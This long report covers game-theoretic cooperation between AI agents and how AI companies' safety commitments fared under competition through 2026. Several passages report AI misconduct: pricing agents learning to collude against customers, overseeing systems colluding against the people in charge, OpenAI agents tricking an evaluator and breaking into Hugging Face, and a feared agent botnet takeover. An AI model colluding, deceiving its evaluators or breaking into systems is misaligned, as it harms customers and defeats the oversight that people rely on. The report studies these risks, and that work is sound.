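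A program that seems trusting can cooperate less than one that seems suspicious. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, with a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The trusting program never exploits a cooperator. But when it meets its copy, Löb's theorem implies that each can prove the other will defect, so both defect, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate.

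Capability also matters. A trusting program that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters can't prove that even an agent that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0 points. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

FairBot also cooperates with agents that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. A developer that builds an unconditional cooperator can thus lose out even to agents that cooperate reliably with each other.

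### Simulations instead of proofs

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the behaviour of a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that run another program to see what it does. Two programs that always did this to each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another.

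A program that Oesterheld published in 2019 avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, they run simulations inside simulations, 99 deep on average, until one cooperates immediately. Each program in the chain then copies the choice of the one it was simulating, so both original programs cooperate. An agent that always defects gets 1.04 points on average against this program, compared with 3 for cooperating.

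Simulating the other agent only requires a runnable copy of it, so this method can handle a neural network that nobody understands. But it fails with three or more players, because each simulation may then start almost two more, and the number grows without limit. If a player simulates only one opponent, chosen at random, and sees it defect, the player may not know whether that opponent defected first or was punishing someone else.

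Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation to run. The programs can then support any feasible result that gives every player more than it could guarantee itself if all the others worked together against it. Without shared random numbers, they cannot support some of these results.

AI systems are unlikely to discover on their own how to cooperate by reading each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even when the programs can read each other. This kind of cooperation would also require rival developers to let each other's agents inspect or run systems that they normally keep secret.

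### Making a clash harmless

Conditional programs can keep agents to an agreement, but they don't determine which agreement to make. Two agents may even commit to incompatible demands, such as 60% of the same resource each, before either learns what the other has done. In their research agenda, Conitzer and Oesterheld treat the choice between equilibria as a problem that affects every other route to cooperation, from repeated dealings to reading each other's code.

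The same two researchers had already proposed a partial solution. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for new instructions that owners can give their agents with a guarantee that no owner will lose, even if nobody can predict how the agents will play. In symbols, a new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on the original game G if

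u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every owner with certainty, where Π is the outcome that the agents reach and u is the owner's payoff.

The main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with oil. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or hold back. Both countries raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war.

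| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The representatives would face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demanded the desert, each country would really get 1 point instead of −3. The other three results would stay the same.

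Each country can agree to the new instructions without knowing how likely a clash is. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each representative demands the desert with probability one quarter, so they clash one time in sixteen. The instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives never clashed, neither country would be worse off under the instructions.

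An armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 points and the unarmed one gets −5, so each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that owners can do this with programs that read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version in which the programs first compute what they would do by default, and change the result only if both sides could do better.

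One owner can sometimes make the change alone. Suppose two robots share a resource. One is tempted to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner could rule out theft and tell the robot to choose between projects as it would have before. The other robot would then have no reason to guard the resource.

The guarantee depends on the agents ignoring options that are always worse and playing games with the same structure in the same way. A representative that knows an unarmed clash is harmless might demand the desert more often, and a country that used to get 1 point might then get 0. The method therefore requires an agent to care about a loss that its owner doesn't suffer. This is easier to achieve by changing a simple agent's rewards than by training a language model.

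Safe Pareto improvements don't exist in every game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) extend them to more games by letting the players pay each other. Their example is a version of Chicken where two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9 points. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

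Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 points on average, but a player that expects to win 5 would refuse. In this version, the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 points and the second player nothing. The second player would never normally do this, but the players can use it in an agreement. They write down their choices in a game of Chicken, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out the actions and transfers of points they agreed in advance. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first gives it 3 points, so they end up with 5 and 3.

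The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays the same. Both players can accept this even if each is sure it would have won. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger. If the players can also make insurance-like contracts with outsiders, safe improvements exist in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's equal loss.

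### Agents that resemble each other

AI systems from different companies are unlikely to exchange their full code soon, but they may know they are similar. Two users often choose the same model, and different models learn from overlapping data. An agent that expects another to reason as it does might cooperate on that basis alone.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express this reasoning as an equilibrium condition. Suppose two agents are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and A's agent believes that if it switches to defecting, B's agent will defect too with probability b. Switching then gives 1 point with probability b and 5 points otherwise, an average of 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 points from cooperation if b is above one half.

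Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate on the grounds that a similar agent will probably do the same. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning because the agent's choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Causal decision theory implies that the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting earns more whatever the other does.

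In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported how nine language models responded to a similarity score between 0% and 100% in five games. They collected ten answers for each decision. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

Six of the nine models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. In a public goods game with more than two players, similarity was much less effective at producing cooperation.

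In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed how to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, which suggests that kindness had little to do with their cooperation. As the score rose, more of them argued that the other player would probably make the same choice, so cooperation was in their own interest.

But the models often trusted meaningless scores. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise when told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Someone could therefore invent a high score to persuade an agent to cooperate, and then exploit that agent.

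The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions closed about 72% of the gap between mutual defection and full cooperation. Scores based on very difficult exam questions closed less than 2%, because the models' answers differed too much. When the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's exam answers and explanations, they closed 62% of the gap. They rated each other as highly similar despite the different answers, so their cooperation was partly based on a mistaken belief.

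### When cooperation harms outsiders

All these remedies help agents reach results that they or their owners prefer, and those results can harm other people. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that researchers can study the same mechanisms to prevent cooperation, for example between pricing agents.

Suppose two companies sell an identical product that costs £10 to make, and 100 customers would each pay up to £16 for it. If both charge £16 and share the customers equally, each company makes £300. If one then cuts its price to £15, it wins all the customers and makes £500, so competition pushes the price down towards £10. Pricing agents that cooperate to keep the price at £16 make the companies £600 in total, but customers pay more than they would if the agents competed.

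Language models can learn to collude without being told that they may cooperate. University at Buffalo's *Robot teamups* (2025) describes an experiment in which two AI assistants acted as companies selling identical products and competing on price. The researchers avoided instructions such as "you may cooperate", but the assistants learned to cooperate to raise their profits. The university's account gives no prices or profits, so it is evidence that agents can collude but doesn't show how much customers would lose. The experiment used models from the time of ChatGPT-4, and newer models may behave differently.

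A developer would also want AI systems not to cooperate when one is checking another. Some methods for overseeing AI depend on systems criticising each other's work or reporting misbehaviour. Duclaux and colleagues note that if each agent gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation means collusion against the people in charge.

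They connect this to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested how programs cooperate when each has only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread. They suggest that developers could make collusion harder by controlling what agents can learn about each other.

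That advice conflicts with the remedies for agents that serve different owners, which need more openness. A developer might have to let its agent reveal a lot to an unfamiliar agent it bargains with, but very little to a system that checks its work. Limiting what the checking system learns would be especially difficult if it runs on the same model as the agent, because each could predict much of the other's behaviour without exchanging information.

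## What competition has done to AI companies' stated intentions

Developers can mean well and still end up in a race, just as well-meaning agents can fail as a group. Several leading AI companies exist because their founders thought somebody else would build AI less safely. Some of these companies wrote down what they would do if safety and competition conflicted, so we can compare their promises with what they did.

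### Better us than them

In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

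The same reasoning requires a company to keep up with the leaders. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how artificial general intelligence affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. ABC15 reports that they cited concerns about governance. *Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers that care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Musk, who had left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead an OpenAI safety team, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new company gave people who worried about safety another place to work but also added a competitor.

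The bet can fail even if the newcomer is more careful. Suppose Google alone would run a 30% risk of disaster, while a newcomer with an even chance of winning would run a 20% risk. The average risk falls to 25%. But if competition adds 6 percentage points to each company's risk, the average becomes 31%, slightly higher than the 30% risk without the newcomer. In the basic race model, too, extra teams usually raise the risk. Nobody can observe what Google would have done without OpenAI, so the founders' bet is very hard to check.

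### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried early on, in its Charter, that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

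In the basic race model's terms, this was a promise to feel no enmity towards a careful rival. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as part of how it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. The promise also applied only if the rival was going to get there first, so a company confident of its own lead would never have to act on it. If two companies each expected to be first, both could make the promise and keep it without either one stopping. Business Standard reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

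*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI and does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This could apply whichever developer is ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

Altman's document omits OpenAI's commitment to step aside for a safer project, but it doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with that clause intact. Euronews (2026) went a little further than the document when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI must update its positions as it learns and would be open about when and why its principles change, but he gave no reason for omitting this commitment.

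Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. This is weaker evidence than a change to a specific promise, since a mission statement doesn't specify what a company must do in any particular case.

### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its process for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the company added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

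It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a similar clause. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

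Whether that contribution is small depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest protections, so a second unprotected model may add little risk. But the risk of an accident grows with each careless company. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its own system, a second company raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, and five companies bring it to 41%. A company that excused its carelessness because others were careless too would be underestimating the risk it added.

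OpenAI's framework has also slowed the company down. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. At that level, the framework requires safeguards even during development. Business Standard reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling, later concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

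The framework probably wasn't the only cause, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face and the company was under heavy scrutiny. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most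 notable part of the policy.

At that time, Anthropic would not consider other companies' language models when it judged how much risk its own models added, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

The table follows the promise through three versions of the policy.

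| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards fall behind | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It pauses training or delays release | Nothing changes, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | It takes interim measures or restricts the model, and pauses training of equally capable ones if security is inadequate | It may lower its required safeguards |
| July 2026 | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | It keeps to the measures it plans to take whatever others do |

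Anthropic also made smaller changes for reasons unrelated to competition. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't develop in clearly separate levels.

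On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 protections. The change made the policy easier to keep, although Anthropic also added thresholds for new dangers, such as AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

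The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

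Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

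Anthropic kept its existing protections and added new duties. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and would lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

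The difference resembles that between two strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Both copy the rival after the first move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two players using the same strategy therefore repeat their first move throughout the race. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's weaker starting point still includes real protections. But if every company waited for strong evidence of its rivals' caution before adding more protections, it is possible that none would add them.

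The new promises also don't cover the most dangerous kind of race, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation because it would have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors.

### Which practices spread

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. In such a race, a developer's good intentions could affect far more than its own models. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies now use filters against bioweapon requests, as Anthropic does. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

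California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Companies therefore cannot drop these frameworks as easily as they could when publishing them was voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why other companies adopted similar rules. In its first policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it was following government proposals and a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. Some companies might have adopted such rules under government pressure even if Anthropic hadn't.

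Most of the practices that spread were ones a company could manage on its own. Anthropic says it implemented its ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost. It once presented other measures, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing its most capable models, as requirements for itself, but now only recommends them to the whole industry. The same companies may therefore be in an assurance game over bioweapon filters and a prisoner's dilemma over long pauses. One company's example can be enough to get others to cooperate in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

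Weaker terms can also spread. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's broad clause about careless rivals first appeared in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. OpenAI announced its own six months later, though this doesn't show that OpenAI copied it. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

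Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are much better, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model to catch up, so the promise works best for inexpensive improvements.

### The people who left

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the companies. In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a successor team in February 2026, after 16 months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several more people who left that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

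On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accuses the two companies of being focused on beating each other.

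Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the risks. Colleagues who judged the company differently had less reason to speak publicly.

Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reports. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier, and the heads of rival companies soon backed him. Amodei accepted that safeguards might not keep pace, but he proposed slowing the whole industry.

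### Pressure or new evidence?

Many critics think competition overrode Anthropic's good intentions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. Anthropic also cited competition as one of its reasons.

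Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had learned which promises were useful. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive after studying it more closely. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very burdensome response. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

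By February 2026 Anthropic had learned that its tests gave unclear warnings and that governments were slow to act, but evidence of danger was also growing. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not yet work coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. He now called the situation "totally different", Business Standard reports.

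Greater danger is a reason for more caution, so it can't by itself explain why a company would drop a promise to pause. The explanation must also include Anthropic's belief that its rivals would keep going if it paused. We can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the revision alone, because a company that cared only about safety might have made the same change if it held that belief, and a company that mainly wanted to win would have found the belief convenient.

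We could learn more from Anthropic's remaining promise, which applies when it has a clear lead. If the company has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If Anthropic broke this promise, it couldn't blame a close rival. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead, and the promise ends as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant.

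## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together

Anthropic's revised policy left it free to keep up with careless rivals, so a slowdown would have to include those rivals. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American developers called for a joint slowdown. By early December, six companies had jointly promised to audit their own safety work but had set no common limit on the speed of development.

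### Five conditions for mutual restraint

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describe careful AI development as a possible collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

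Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It gets a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperating is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this condition. The table applies them to the assurance game from the start of the report, where a is 3, b is 0, c is 2 and d is 1. When one payoff changes, the other three stay the same.

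| Factor | What it means | Example | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems likely to cooperate | p rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator earns less | c falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

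In the prisoner's dilemma, where c is 5, trust helps only after something changes the payoffs so that a developer gains less from exploiting a careful rival than from cooperating with it.

Fear of a disaster strengthens the last factor only if holding back gives a company some protection. In Tan's model, a company that holds back still suffers from its rival's disaster, so a worse disaster lowers b and d equally and changes nothing.

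Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. For example, they could agree on a minimum standard of testing and then compete to build the best product that meets it. Pacing requires more of them, because it limits how fast they improve their models, which is much of what they compete on.

### The petition and the September essay

Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January that they would favour a pause if everyone joined, which is the preference of players in an assurance game. But a company that intended to race could have said the same, since it would have to act on the statement only if every rival stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to a similar pledge from Anthropic in June, calling it a pledge "that never has to be kept".

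In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The petition has gathered more than 1,300 signatures.

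The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the petition, and that Altman told an interviewer the same day that the industry might have to pace AI development.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the petition partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A public list of names shows each company that the others may also prefer a joint slowdown, which raises trust but has little effect on the other four factors. Signing required almost nothing of the companies, and Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the petition asked for preparations, not for a slower pace at that time.

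On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

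His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei expects that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in models capable enough to show it. He adds that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work without losing their commercial advantage. In terms of the five factors, outside evaluators would raise trust, while common limits would reduce both a careful company's exposure and a careless one's advantage.

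Amodei's rivals responded within hours, but mostly in general terms. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", while Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path but details still had to be worked out. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and made the only specific promise, that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

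President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay by the blogger Alberto, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". His rejection mattered because Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

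Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
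3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also provides for no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while taking very different risks.

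The accord could help a company catch its own mistakes. It does less to reassure competitors, because it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

Other industries have tried regulating themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect each other's plants and share good practice. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The AI companies' accord has no such regulator.

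Gan applied the race model with three developers and a shared disaster to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the race. Each developer can still choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and it gains as much as before by speeding up.

Better audits could still reduce the danger, although developers would again respond by racing harder. In Gan's example, audits that made safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. The risk would fall to 63% if developers didn't speed up in response. With the same audits and a common rule on speed, it would be about 5%.

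The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. In Gan's model, this would make the controls binding but still leave the choice of speed to each developer. The model doesn't cover how well the monitoring works, so an auditor who discovered a dangerous AI model in time to stop it could do more good than these figures suggest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can withhold a finished model from the public and still use it to build the next one, without rivals being able to see it from outside. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Government supervisors already do something similar at banks, where they sometimes work alongside the staff.

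Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

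These arrangements have also produced unflattering findings. In November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, METR published an assessment of his company based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the acceleration came from AI's help with research.

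The same assessment shows why it is hard to reassure a rival. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Competitors therefore had to rely largely on METR's judgement. In a close race, a company has good reasons to be open about safety and to keep its methods secret, but these aims conflict.

Evaluators also need something definite to verify. Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave companies with no sharp line between keeping it and breaking it. Pacing has this problem, because it is much harder for an evaluator to confirm that a company improved its models at a reasonable rate than to confirm that it didn't start a training run before January. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers the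 word "pacing" to "pause".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to improve its models' security and alignment, and no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

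The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work was exempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to add more than a hundred others. Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

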